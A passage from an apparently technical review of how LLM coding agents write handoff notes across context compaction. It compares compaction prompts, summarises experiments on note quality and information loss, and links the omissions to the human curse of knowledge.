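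OpenAI's advice on GPT-6.2 deals with a similar problem where the reader is a person. OpenAI says that on long tasks, the model's final answer may contain abbreviations that it or other agents adopted while working. It suggests a prompt that asks the model to treat the final answer as the user's first look at the work. The prompt explains that the interface collapses the earlier progress updates when it shows the answer. No memory is at risk here, but the model may wrongly assume that the user has read the updates, or it may have trouble dropping the abbreviations. Either problem could also make a note hard for a later instance to understand, even if the writer knew exactly what a reset would erase.

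### How compaction prompts describe the reader

Harnesses that use compaction ask a model for a summary, and the wording of the request implies who will read it. The default prompt in Anthropic's *Compaction* uses the same "you" for the writer and the reader. It asks for a summary "so you can continue to make progress" in "a future context", and warns that the raw history may not be accessible there and that the summary will replace it.

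Codex CLI, OpenAI's open-source coding agent, instead presents the summary's writer and reader as different models. *Codex Compression (Compaction)* (sam-saffron-jarvis, 2026) reproduces a prompt that tells the model to write "a handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task". The harness then prefaces the finished summary with text that begins "Another language model started to solve this problem". An earlier version of the prompt, which the developer aibrahim-oai (2025) added in July 2025, cast the model as an outside observer, "a summarization assistant" looking at a conversation between a user and "a coding-focused AI (Codex)".

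Claude Code treats compaction as an interruption in a continuing session. According to Decode Claude's *Inside Claude Code's Compaction System*, a third-party analysis, the harness reopens the five most recent files after a compaction and sends Claude an instruction to resume without asking the user again what they want.

| How the wording presents the reader | What it gets right | What it could obscure |
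|---|---|---|
| "You", in a future context (Anthropic's compaction prompt) | The reader has the same weights and the same task | The reader will not remember, although this prompt adds that the history will be replaced |
| "Another LLM" (Codex CLI) | The reader does not share the writer's context | The reader is usually the same model and needs little background |
| The same agent, resuming (Claude Code's message after compaction) | The task has not changed | Some of what the agent knew has gone |

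None of these descriptions is simply false, because everyday words such as "you" and "another" were not made for a reader that has the writer's weights but none of its context. In Codex, the same model normally writes the summary and continues from it. But if the user switches to a model with a smaller window that can't fit the conversation, the harness has the old model write the summary first, so the reader really is another model. In both cases, the prompt is accurate about the most important fact, that the reader wasn't there for the conversation.

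The Codex prompt also doesn't tell the writer that the harness passes on the user's most recent messages, up to 20,000 tokens, along with the summary. A writer that knew this could use less of the summary to repeat the user's requests and more to record what it had found out. sam-saffron-jarvis explains that Codex uses this arrangement only with models from other providers. For OpenAI's own models, according to *Context Compaction Showdown* (Vaughan, 2026), the company's server returns the summary in encrypted form, then decrypts it on the next turn and adds a handoff prompt. Users therefore can't find out what those models are told about their own compaction by reading the files on their computers.

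A researcher could easily test whether the wording matters by changing only what a compaction prompt calls the reader and comparing the summaries. If the shared-memory assumption is common, summaries written for "you" should contain more reminders of things the reader never saw, while those written for "another LLM" should contain more background the reader doesn't need.

### Code that the agent cannot see

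Compaction is normally done by what Waites calls "specialised code outside the agent, invisible to it". In Codex, the harness checks the number of tokens before each new user message and while the agent is working, and by default it compacts the context at 90% of the window. It adds a request for a summary to the end of the conversation, then builds a new history from the model's reply and the recent user messages. The instance that writes the summary sees the request, but the history passed to the next instance omits it, along with almost everything else.

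Waites's system hides even more from the working agent. A second agent watches the token count, pauses the working agent, copies its memory, summarises the copy and replaces the original with the summary. The working agent never sees a request for a summary and can't choose what to keep. If it later relies on a poor summary, its beliefs when the summary was written can't be to blame, because it didn't write the summary.

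Even when a harness gives a warning, the agent may not receive it. After a user-requested compaction, Codex displays a notice telling the user that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate, and advising them to start a new thread when possible. The same information would give the agent a reason to check a summary before relying on it.

### Where these beliefs come from

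The prompt is the best-supported source of these beliefs. One line about past compactions corrected the answers of Waites's agent, and Cognition changed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour by changing the context window the model appeared to have. Both changes altered what the model could learn about its situation without altering its weights. The evidence is still thin, as it comes from one conversation and one company's report.

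Training after a model's initial learning from text is another likely source. Igbinedion and colleagues showed that further training can make a model complain less about its limits, though this doesn't explain how the original models came to complain. The difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also fits, apart from the complication about token counts. The blogger Kellogg guessed in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (2025), published the same day as Cognition's post, that Anthropic had trained the model inside Claude Code. A model trained for long in a harness that compacts its context might well learn to summarise aggressively near the end of that context. The guess is plausible, but Kellogg's only evidence is the resemblance between the model's behaviour and the harness's.

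A model could have outdated beliefs about its context window because its training data was mostly written before anyone could describe that model, so what it has read concerns its predecessors. Similarly, Anthropic reports that its engineer needed several rounds of prompting to get Claude to build working agents into applications, because the relevant knowledge was recent and thinly covered in the training data. A model with a million-token window might assume that it has the 200,000 tokens of earlier Claude models. This doesn't explain Sonnet 4.5's errors very well, since 200,000 tokens was its ordinary limit and the API normally provides the figure.

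Text about people would best explain why a model might assume that later instances share its memory, but this explanation has the least evidence. As discussed in the first section, a model might pick up the assumption from authors who remember their own day. Chats in which users write as if the assistant remembers too could reinforce it. But people also write wills, recipes and instructions for whoever takes over the night shift, and a model could learn from those how to write for someone who was not there. To find out which influence is stronger, researchers could compare the notes a model writes before and after its later training, or train small models on different amounts of each kind of writing.

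## Notes that leave out what only the writer knew

An agent can leave a fact out of its note while the fact is still in its context. The agent repairing dropped connections knew which of three fixes had worked and which file still needed it, but it named neither in its note, "apply the fix we settled on to the second config". It also left out why it had chosen that fix and which two had failed.

These gaps cause problems at different times. An unexplained phrase like "the fix we settled on" immediately stops the reader or leaves it guessing. A missing reason matters only if something changes, for example if the user asks for a shorter timeout and the reader can't tell whether the chosen fix depended on the old timeout. Leaving out failed attempts does no harm until the reader thinks of trying one of them, which a copy of the same model is rather likely to do.

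### Incomplete notes in deployed agents

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares an agent on a long project to engineers working in shifts, who each arrive with no memory of the previous shift. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 could not build a production-quality web application over many context windows from only a short request, such as one to clone the claude.ai website. The model tended to attempt the whole application at once and often ran out of context partway through, so the next session started with a feature "half-implemented and undocumented".

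The agent seems to have written nothing about these features, so we can't tell what it expected its reader to remember. It might have assumed its memory would persist, or it might have meant to document each feature once it worked and misjudged how much context it had left. Under the current rules, Opus 4.5 receives no running count of its tokens, which would make that misjudgement easier.

Anthropic's remedy fits the second explanation better. One agent split the specification into a list of tasks. Another then implemented one feature at a time and left files for the next session. Smaller tasks give an agent more natural points to write notes, and leave less unfinished if the context runs out. This would do little for an agent that writes its notes on time but writes them as if the reader had seen the work.

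Cognition had a different problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote many notes without being asked. *Proactive Agent State Externalization*, Balic's guide for developers based on Cognition's post, describes summaries and notes that the model saved in files such as CHANGELOG.md. Balic says these notes are often incomplete or lack crucial context, and that an agent relying on them alone can perform worse. His account is secondhand and gives no examples of the missing details or figures for the loss in performance.

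Balic also warns that models may use more tokens on documentation than on the problem itself, so the notes were probably not incomplete because the models wrote too little. A model that fully expected to remember its work would have little reason to write such notes. The omissions therefore look more like a failure to choose the right details than a sign that the models believed nothing would be lost. This inference is weak, though, because training could have made the models write notes out of habit, whatever they expect to happen to their memory.

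Agents also lose knowledge between separate jobs. Dolezal (2026), in *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory*, examined 107 coding sessions on a software library from the company Vercel and found 68 facts that came up again on different tickets. Agents learned one build requirement in 59 sessions, across 40 tickets. In one of them, the agent's tests could not import a package that was on the machine because its compiled output was missing. The article appeared on the blog of Dosu, which sells shared memory for agents and so has an interest in the finding. The jobs were not handoffs, so the repetition shows how much agents relearn when nobody passes a fact on, but very little about what they believe.

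The reports from Anthropic and Cognition concern models from 2025, and Anthropic warns that the assumptions built into a harness "can go stale as models improve". In *Working at the frontier*, an Anthropic customer story from July 2026, Cognition's head of research, Silas Alberti, describes Claude Fable 5 as the first Claude model he would trust to leave running overnight. That suggests progress on long tasks, but it doesn't measure the quality of the model's notes.

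### What readers lose when they have only the files

The handoff experiment by KC and Budathoki, which supplied the earlier figures for Qwen, is the most careful measurement so far of the harm such gaps do. It used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent tries to resolve a real issue in a software project and its success is judged by official tests. All the tasks came from the difficulty bands of 15 minutes to one hour and one to four hours.

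Qwen began every task. The researchers interrupted it after its first edit to the source code, after the first test result that followed an edit, and after its first edit in response to a failed test. All 75 runs reached the first two points and 31 reached the third, which gave 181 interruptions. At each one, the researchers froze the files and had a fresh agent take over with one of four handoffs:

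- **Files only.** The reader got the original task and the files as the writer had left them.
- **Full log.** The reader also got every command, edit, result and message up to the interruption.
- **Summary.** The reader got a free-form account of the earlier work in place of the log.
- **Structured note.** The reader got a form with fixed fields. Software filled in the facts it could extract, such as the changed files and the latest test command. A model filled in the rest, including observed failures, remaining uncertainty and the recommended next action.

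Three models served as readers, and each completed 724 runs. The table gives the median number of events and the share of tasks solved.

| Handoff | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 events, 46.4% solved | 49 events, 42.5% solved | 175 events, 34.3% solved |
| Full log | 41 events, 52.5% solved | 21 events, 49.2% solved | 73 events, 49.2% solved |
| Summary | 53 events, 51.4% solved | 33 events, 44.2% solved | 123 events, 43.6% solved |
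| Structured note | 55 events, 50.8% solved | 39 events, 43.6% solved | 125 events, 44.8% solved |

Every handoff that included information about the earlier work reduced the median number of events by 20% to 59% and total prompt tokens by 42% to 63%. The full log made the first prompt about twelve times as long, but it still saved tokens because its readers needed fewer steps, and each step sends the context to the model again. The savings held when the researchers repeated 40 of the Qwen handoffs three times each. They also found savings in a larger set of 6,120 runs in which Gemma and Devstral took turns starting the tasks.

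The full log raised the share of tasks solved for all three readers, by 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points, but summaries and structured notes produced a statistically significant gain only for Devstral.

Devstral's gain is weaker evidence than it looks that notes help agents finish work. At 61 of the 181 interruptions, the code already passed the official tests, and the reader only had to leave it working. Devstral did so in 77.0% of these cases with the files alone and in 98.4% with a summary. Converted back into runs, the paper's percentages show a net gain of 17 solved tasks for Devstral with the summary, 13 of them from not breaking a repair that was already correct. On the 110 tasks that still needed work, Devstral's success rate rose only from 13.6% to 16.4%, and Gemma's fell slightly, from 17.3% to 15.5%.

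So the most valuable information in a note for Devstral was often that the work was nearly done, which is hard to tell from the files alone. An agent that finds an unexplained edit has to decide whether it is a finished repair, a failed experiment or something in between, and Devstral sometimes decided wrongly.

Knowledge of failed attempts seems to matter most after a test has failed and the writer has begun to respond. At the 31 interruptions of this kind, Devstral solved 19.4% of tasks with the files alone and 38.7% with a summary. Qwen improved from 35.5% to 45.2%, but Gemma fell from 38.7% to 32.3%. These differences amount to between two and six tasks, so they are suggestive at best.

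### Details missing from notes that someone asked for

Comparing the full log with the summary gives a rough idea of what the summaries left out. With a summary, Qwen and Gemma each needed 12 more events at the median than with the log, and Devstral needed 50 more. The same omission can therefore hinder one reader much more than another. Devstral may have been worse at reconstructing what was missing, but the experiment doesn't isolate the reason.

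When KC and Budathoki inspected runs by hand, they found compact notes that kept the general story but left out an exact test command or a warning that mattered for the next edit. In one task from the testing tool pytest, the structured note left it unclear whether the writer's change had passed its tests. The reader of that note failed, as did the reader with only the files, while the readers of the summary and the full log succeeded. In one task from the documentation tool Sphinx, only the reader of the full log succeeded. In another, only the reader of the structured note did, and that note identified the bug, the relevant test and the writer's doubts about its own partial fix. These cases compare single runs, so chance may have decided some of them, but they show why no format is always best. A form with fixed fields can prompt a writer to include its doubts, but it can also lead the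 writer to leave out a clue that doesn't fit any field.

These omissions are weak evidence about what agents believe, because the working agent did not decide to write the notes. After each interruption, a model received the log of events and a request for a note of at most 1,600 tokens, so the writer never had to foresee losing its context. The request for the structured note also set the topics and included a field for failures, so the writer didn't have to notice that its reader would need to know about a failed test. *Handoff Debt* measures how useful notes are to a reader, but it can't show whether an agent in the middle of a repair would have thought to write one, or what it would have included.

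The experiment favored the notes in two other ways. Every reader received the original task, so readers still had any requirement that a note omitted. The readers' totals also exclude the work of writing the notes, which Hunt and colleagues found was enough to cancel the saving when an agent resumed only once.

Letting the reader look up whatever the note lacks may not solve the problem. Wang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tested a version of this idea with four models and 176 combinations of settings. In some of them, the harness removed older material from the context but let the agent recover it. The models rarely did so, and the option did not improve accuracy. Perhaps they seldom needed the removed material, or perhaps they didn't know what they were missing. A reader that sees "the fix we settled on" can tell there is something to look up, but it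 has no reason to search for a failed attempt it has never heard of.

This would help explain why the full log did so well in KC and Budathoki's experiment. Their readers had the log in their prompts and came across the failures without having to look for them.

A harness can also save decisions and their reasons as the work proceeds. *ESAA-Conversational* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a shared log for developers who switch between coding agents from different companies. According to the paper, an agent that takes over may not know which alternatives the previous one rejected, which decisions it made or which tasks are still open. The system copies the visible conversation into the log automatically, so agents don't have to remember to write it down. They can use a separate command to record a decision, with its rationale and links to the messages behind it.

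The log still leaves out the agents' hidden reasoning and the raw output of their tools. If an agent ran a test, saw it fail and moved on without telling the user, the log would not include the failure unless the agent chose to record it. The paper's evidence is a case study of the system's own development, with 570 logged events. It shows that the arrangement is workable but not how much it helps, because there was no comparison with agents that lacked the log.

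### The curse of knowledge

People also leave things out of messages, even when they know the recipient wasn't there. One cause is what psychologists call the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of ignoring what one knows when addressing or reasoning about someone who doesn't know it. For example, someone giving directions may say "turn left at the old bakery" to a person they know is visiting, because the building is obviously the old bakery to anyone who has lived in the town long enough.

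Fussell and Krauss (1989), in *The Effects of Intended Audience on Message Production and Comprehension*, had students describe abstract figures, either for their own later use or for another student. The descriptions for other people were longer and more literal. When the students later matched descriptions to figures, they did best with their own and worst with those that other students had written for themselves. People evidently adjust to their audience, and their private notes work well for them but badly for anyone else.

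An agent facing a context reset falls between these two cases. It is nominally writing for itself, but its reader, like the other student, lacks the private associations that make a short personal note useful. An agent that has learned from people how to write notes to oneself could therefore write in the wrong style, particularly if the prompt calls the reader "you".

People are also poor at predicting changes in their own memories. In *A Stability Bias in Human Memory*, Kornell and Bjork (2009) told participants they would study a list of word pairs between one and four times before a test. The participants predicted little or no benefit from the extra study, but their recall improved a great deal. When asked directly, they said that studying leads to learning, although they hadn't used this belief in their predictions. Earlier work by Koriat and colleagues had found a similar neglect of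 forgetting, and Kornell and Bjork concluded from both results that people tend to assume their memories will stay about as accessible as they are now.

The two human errors correspond to different explanations of a bad note. Under the curse of knowledge, people misjudge what someone else can understand, which can happen even when they have an accurate picture of their own memory. In an agent, that would be a competence limit. Stability bias is a mistake about one's own memory, and people can make it even if they can state the correct principle, so the equivalent in an agent would be a false self-model. In either case, the agent would correctly describe how its memory works if asked, so its answer would be a poor test of why the note went wrong.

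### Characters who know what their model knows

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) reports a large experiment on whether language models have something like the curse of knowledge, though it concerns fiction rather than notes. The experiment tested models that speak as characters in games. In a typical scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The character overhears them but doesn't understand Spanish, and a companion then asks what they said. The model can read the Spanish sentence, and it can also tell from a description of the scene that the character can't understand it.

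A character might mention a warehouse by luck, so each of the 480 scenes had a twin that was identical except for the hidden object and place. Zhang scored each reply as

$$D = I(\text{target}) - I(\text{foil})$$

where the first term is 1 if the reply contains the hidden object or place from its own scene and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same for the twin's. Lucky guesses cancel out on average. A score of 100 percentage points would mean that every reply used the fact that the character couldn't know.

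Across 11 open-weight models, the average score was 66.7 points when the character did not know the language and 72.2 points when the character could not hear the speech. The models could usually tell whether the character understood the language. When asked separately, out of character, ten of the 11 answered correctly for at least 87% of scenes. On the scenes where they answered correctly, the score was 68.4 points, no lower than for the full set. In one reply, the character claimed not to understand a word but then mentioned the parking lot.

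Further tests found the same result with actions the character couldn't see and private messages it couldn't read. The leaked facts also affected what characters did. When four of the models had a character choose between two places to search, moving the hidden object to the other place raised the share of characters who looked there by 49 to 63 percentage points.

The strongest proprietary models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 scored at most 1 point in the main tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored at most 5.4. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored 26.0 points for an unknown language, but this fell to 3.0 when the researcher let it reason for longer. All of these models still passed on information that their characters were allowed to know, so they weren't just refusing to answer.

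Models that behaved well in one format could behave worse in another. Gemma-4-31B's score for unheard speech rose from 0 to 62 when only the layout of the scene description changed. When several such changes were combined, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 0 to 21 and Sonnet 5.5's from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1.

### How far the result applies to notes

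Characters in Zhang's scenes give away too much because the model uses knowledge they lack, while a bad note leaves out too much because its writer relies on knowledge the reader lacks. Both tasks require the model to track what someone else knows and write to fit that knowledge instead of everything in its own context. Zhang shows that many models can correctly describe what a character knows and then fail to use that description. This makes it more plausible that an agent could know its reader will start fresh and still write "the fix we settled on".

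But a model could leak secrets for reasons unrelated to poor notes. The companion in the scene asks a question, and a model may answer it because it was trained to be helpful. A model that tends to pass on everything it knows would keep secrets badly but write rather good notes. Zhang offers a different explanation, that fiction writers often translate foreign speech for the reader and report things the characters failed to notice, so models are used to continuing a scene with full knowledge of it. Models that wrote the character's line as the scene's author leaked nearly as much as models playing the character, which supports this explanation. Coding sessions have no tradition of telling the reader what the characters missed, so this explanation doesn't carry over to them either.

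The scenes are also short and contain a single hidden fact, which the question usually draws attention to. A coding session may contain hundreds of facts, and nobody points out the one missing from the note, so the writer's task might be harder than the character's. But companies that run coding agents often use strong proprietary models, and most of those did well in Zhang's main tests. The sensitivity to layout may be the most useful result for harness designers, because it suggests that a model could write good notes under one compaction prompt and poor notes under another that contains the same facts.

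One of Zhang's prompts had the model first list what the character could perceive and understand, then answer from the list. This reduced the leak by about 65% on average, but it worked only for models that could write the list without including the hidden fact. A harness could similarly prompt a writer, before it starts the note, to list what its reader will have. Zhang's more reliable remedy was to give the model only what the character could perceive, which reduced the average leak to zero.

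A writer can't read its note without its own context, but a harness could show the draft to a fresh instance and ask what it would do next. The fresh instance lacks that context, so it can't fill the gaps from memory. If it asked which fix the note meant, the writer could still answer. Liu's team did something similar when it reworded its prepared notes until a model could pass a test on them. The check requires an extra call to the model before the harness clears the writer's context. It would catch unexplained references more easily than omitted failures, since a fresh instance can't ask about an attempt it has no reason to suspect.

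### Two readings of one omission

Here is a better version of the note about the configuration files, with invented details:

> In gateway.conf, set the keep-alive time to 60 seconds, as already done in proxy.conf, where it stopped the dropped connections. Don't enlarge the connection pool (out of memory after an hour) or add retries (no effect).

It is only about 25 words longer than the original, so the writer must have left this information out for some reason other than saving space.

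On one reading, the writer assumed the reader would remember the session and wrote the note as a reminder. That one false belief would explain every gap, because a reader who remembered the session would know which fix and which file the note referred to, and would not need to be told about the two failures.

On the other reading, the writer knew that its reader would have none of this but fell under the curse of knowledge. It had seen one discussion of fixes, which ended in one choice, and had worked on two configuration files in a definite order. Each phrase in the note therefore had only one meaning to the writer, and the note looked complete. To see that it wasn't, the writer would have had to imagine a folder with five configuration files. The failed fixes seemed irrelevant because a reader who knows which fix to apply has little need to hear about the others. They matter only because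 the reader can't identify the right fix, a problem the writer hadn't noticed.

The rest of the note could favour one of these readings. If it had begun by explaining that the service was dropping connections and that the user wanted this repaired, the phrase "the fix we settled on" would look more like a lapse in perspective, because a writer that expected its reader to remember the session would have no reason to explain the task. If the note had been just as cryptic about everything else, including the purpose of the work, it would fit the shared-memory assumption better, although a writer hurrying near its context limit could have written the same thing.

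## Notes that leave out what the writer had not worked out

If the agent repairing the web service had lost its context before it found out why connections were dropping, its note could not have named the cause, however well it wrote or understood its own memory. The next instance would be no better off than if the writer had known the cause and left it out. On a real repository, researchers usually can't tell whether the writer omitted the cause or never found it, because nobody recorded what the writer had understood.

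Liu separated them using the text games mentioned earlier. The researcher knows every rule of these games, so a grader can check a note against a complete list of what it should contain.

### Games whose rules fit in a note

There are 56 games, which Liu calls worlds. The agent reads a short text screen, replies with one to five actions and sees the resulting screen. A life ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or sets off a rule that stops play. Nobody tells the agent what the goal is. A row of five marks on the screen shows its progress, and its score for a life is the highest mark it reached.

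One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps can be off, dim, bright or blinking, and their states show how the agent must set the dials. Pressing one button starts a timed operation and earns the first mark. Pressing the other completes it, but only if the dials match the lamps and the agent has made one move in between. If three moves pass without a correct completion, everything stops. Four completions light all the marks.

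A newcomer sees only that lamps change and lives end. If it completes an operation by luck, it may conclude that the dials always belong in that position. The mistake would show in the next life, because each world has 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values, and consecutive lives never use the same version. When Liu replayed one version's solution on another, it reached the goal in at most 5% of cases. A useful note therefore has to contain rules that hold in every version.

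For each world, a prepared note explains all of these rules in at most 300 characters, with a median of 253. With this note, the weakest of the six models tested reached the goal in 95.8% of lives, compared with 0.6% without it. The gap is partly by design, since Liu used the same model to screen the worlds and dropped four of the original 60. Still, it shows that 300 characters are enough, and that agents fail in these worlds mainly because they don't know the rules.

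### Six ways to start a life

Liu compared six conditions. The letters stand for the average scores.

| Condition | What the player starts with | What the writer of the note can read |
|---|---|---|
| Solo (S) | Nothing | No note |
| Relay (R) | A note of at most 300 characters | The note it inherited and its own life |
| Compaction relay (C) | A note of at most 300 characters | The same, plus the record of every earlier life |
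| Record relay (F) | The record of every earlier life | No note |
| Memory (M) | Its own conversation from all earlier lives | No note |
| Oracle (O) | The prepared note | Written by the designer, who knows the rules |

Solo and Oracle each consist of one life. The other four conditions are sequences of eight lives, using the same versions of a world in the same order. In Memory, one agent plays all eight lives, while the relays use a fresh agent for each. A record contains the screens and actions of a life but not the agent's reasoning. Scores for the sequences are averages over the last four lives, when the agents have had time to learn.

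The handoff loss is M − R, the difference between one agent that remembers everything and a chain of agents that pass on notes. It splits into three parts:

$$M - R = (M - F) + (F - C) + (C - R)$$

M − F measures the loss from changing the agent, because both sides have the whole history but only the Memory agent lived through it. F − C measures the loss from compressing once, because the player gets 300 characters written from the full record instead of the record. C − R measures the loss from compressing repeatedly. Both chains use notes of the same length, but each writer in Relay works from only the previous note and a single life.

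### All six models lose something

| Model | Solo | Relay | Memory | Oracle | Share of learning lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% |

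The last column divides the handoff loss by the Memory agent's gain over an agent that knew nothing. For GPT-6.1 Sol, that is (4.41 − 3.77) / (4.41 − 1.96), or 26%. Every model did far better with the notes than without them, but after eight lives most chains performed only as well as a single agent had after about four.

The loss depended on how hard a world was for the model. In the 13 worlds that the Memory agent for GPT-6.1 Sol solved within two lives, the loss was 0.03 marks. It was 0.62 in the 20 worlds solved in the third or fourth life, and 1.01 in the 23 that the agent solved later or never solved. A writer that can work out a world in one life has a finished result to report. The two strongest models lost most in the worlds with machines, such as the one with the dials, where a player has to compare several configurations to learn what a lamp means. The weaker models learned little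 in those worlds even with full memory, so they had little to lose there. They lost most in worlds that the strong models found easy.

### Where the loss comes from

Liu ran all four sequences for three models, using the ten worlds where each model's loss was largest. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the scores were R = 1.65, C = 3.47, F = 4.29 and M = 4.24. The decomposition is then

$$4.24 - 1.65 = (4.24 - 4.29) + (4.29 - 3.47) + (3.47 - 1.65)$$

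$$2.59 = -0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82$$

| Model | Handoff loss | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Changing the agent caused about no loss, as the second section reported. Letting the writer read the full record recovered 70% of the loss for Sol and 82% for Astra, although the notes were no longer than before. Astra's 82% should be read with care, because compressing once accounted for a further 55% of its loss. The two shares total more than 100% because changing the agent helped. Measured against what fresh agents achieved with the full record, writing from the record recovered about 60% of the gap for Astra and 69% for Sol. For Terra, the weakest of the three, writing from the record recovered only 40% of the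 loss, and fitting the record into 300 characters caused slightly more loss than compressing repeatedly did.

These numbers are probably also too high because Liu picked the worlds with the largest measured losses, and some of those losses must have been bad luck in the Relay runs. The main finding still holds, at least for the two strong models. On all 56 worlds, writing from the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks Sol had lost, or about 61%. On the 29 worlds where Liu ran this condition for Astra, it recovered 0.45 of 0.54.

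### Longer notes help more than better instructions

Liu also varied the length of the notes and the request to the writer, again on the ten worst worlds. These are the results for GPT-6.1 Sol:

| Note | Limit in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 300 | 1.65 |
| Plain request | 600 | 2.48 |
| Plain request | 1,500 | 3.83 |
| Plain request | 3,000 | 3.65 |
| Revise the inherited note | 300 | 1.98 |
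| Ledger of what is confirmed, ruled out and open | 300 | 1.57 |
| Ledger of what is confirmed, ruled out and open | 600 | 1.95 |
| Mark what was verified and record what remains unexplained | 1,500 | 3.49 |
| Plain request, writer reads the full record | 300 | 3.47 |
| Plain request, writer reads the full record | 1,500 | 3.47 |

No rewording of the request helped nearly as much as giving the writer the record or more room. The ledger did worse than the plain request at both lengths. This makes templates look like an unpromising way to fix bad notes, although training writers rather than instructing them might still work.

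Longer notes help even though 300 characters are enough for all the rules, as shown by the writer with the full record, who gained nothing from the extra room. Liu suggests that a longer note partly stands in for the record, because it has space for observations as well as conclusions. The sizes fit this suggestion. A typical life allows 33 moves and a typical opening screen has 187 characters, so even at five moves per reply, a full life would produce at least seven screens, or roughly 1,300 characters. A note of 1,500 characters could hold most of that, while a note of 300 could hold less than a quarter.

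### What the notes contained

Each world has five to eight facts, 323 in all, and a multiple-choice question about each. To grade a note, Liu gave it to a language model with no other information about the world and had the model answer the questions. Every question had an option for when the note did not contain the answer, so each fact was graded as right, wrong or absent. Two graders agreed on 91% of 1,591 judgements.

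After the first life, GPT-6.1 Sol's Relay notes had 30% of the facts right. This rose to 50% by the fifth life and did not improve after that. In the machine worlds, its late notes had only 17% right. Most of the remaining facts were missing from the notes. Wrong statements made up 6% of the facts in Sol's late notes and 4% in Astra's.

If one of Sol's notes had a fact right, the next note also had it right 89% of the time. But a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. When a fact was wrong, the next writer corrected it in 16% of cases and repeated it in 60%. Astra's figures were similar.

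On a set of mostly difficult worlds, giving the writer the full record raised the share of facts that late notes stated correctly from 24% to 47% for Sol and from 40% to 54% for Astra. Even with the full record, about half the facts were missing or wrong.

Another grader classified each claim in the late notes as a true rule, a false claim or a record of a single game. In the ten worlds where Sol lost most, 16% of the claims were true rules, 18% were false and 65% described single games. In ten worlds without a loss, the figures were 44%, 8% and 48%. So the writers in difficult worlds still had things to write. In one machine world, the writers in the chain kept recording guesses about what had ended each life, and only the writers with the full record found the rule.

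### What the writers knew about their readers

Each writer read in the request that its note was "for the next player", who would play in the same world from a different starting situation. The writers therefore had little reason to expect the reader to remember the last game. From the second life on, each writer had also just played using such a note.

Comparing the two kinds of notes gives stronger evidence. Relay and Compaction relay used the same request and the same reader, and differed only in what the writer could read. If the writers had a false belief about their readers' memory, they presumably had it in both conditions, so that belief can't explain the 1.82-mark difference. This part of the loss points to a competence limit, specifically incomplete understanding.

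The loss from compressing once is harder to interpret. A writer that assumed its reader shared its memory could leave out a rule it had found in the record, though the wording of the request makes this unlikely. A simpler explanation is that the writer had trouble choosing and phrasing the right details, which fits the larger loss for the weaker model.

Liu used the writers' notes and their readers' scores to infer what the writers had understood. Nobody gave the writers the multiple-choice questions, so a writer could have worked out a rule but left it out of its note in favour of something that seemed more urgent. Asking each writer the questions just before it wrote its note would show whether it had worked out the rule, and the materials for this test already exist.

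The study also doesn't test whether agents foresee a reset when nobody tells them about it. The writers always received a request for a note at a fixed point, along with a description of the reader. An agent in the middle of a repair may get neither. An agent that wrongly expected its context to last could do well in Liu's experiment but leave no note when a harness cleared its context without warning.

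The worlds are also small and artificial, and Liu does not claim that losses in software engineering would be the same size. Coding agents usually start with a description of the task, as KC and Budathoki's did, while these players had to discover even the goal. Liu ran the Record relay on only ten worlds for each of three models, and DeepSeek played only 31 of the worlds. The code is not public, so other researchers can't easily repeat the runs.

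### Summaries of summaries

Despite its name, Compaction relay is not how agents usually compact their context. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that existing agents carry the compacted context forward, so each later compaction works on text that already contains the previous summary. It can only discard more of the earlier session. If H is the record, Z₁ the first summary and Z₂ a summary written from Z₁ without access to H, then

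$$I(H; Z_2) \le I(H; Z_1)$$

where I measures how much one text reveals about another. Later work can add new information, but rewriting the summary can't restore what it has lost about the old work. Deployed agents are therefore closer to Relay.

A small experiment in *What to Keep, What to Forget* shows the loss with facts that an agent only had to remember. A model with 1.5 billion parameters read a long document in pieces, then had to recall the 12 facts it contained. When it repeatedly replaced its memory with a new summary, it recalled between 33% and 56% of them, and did worst when it summarised most often. When it could fetch the relevant piece from an archive, it recalled about 95%. Repetition can't account for the whole gap, because the summarising model lost over 40% of the facts even at its best. Some of the gap must come from a weak model writing poor summaries, or from the advantage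 of seeing the question before searching the archive.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines lessons that agents draw from past tasks and keep revising. In one test, GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 visual puzzles without any memory. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions and had it write lessons from the same puzzles into a memory. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons from the whole set at once, but when it worked from the same solutions and updated the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy had fallen to 52.6% after ten rounds.

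The researchers also took the update process apart on a larger stream of puzzles.

| How the agent updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons without editing them | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw solutions | 76.6% |

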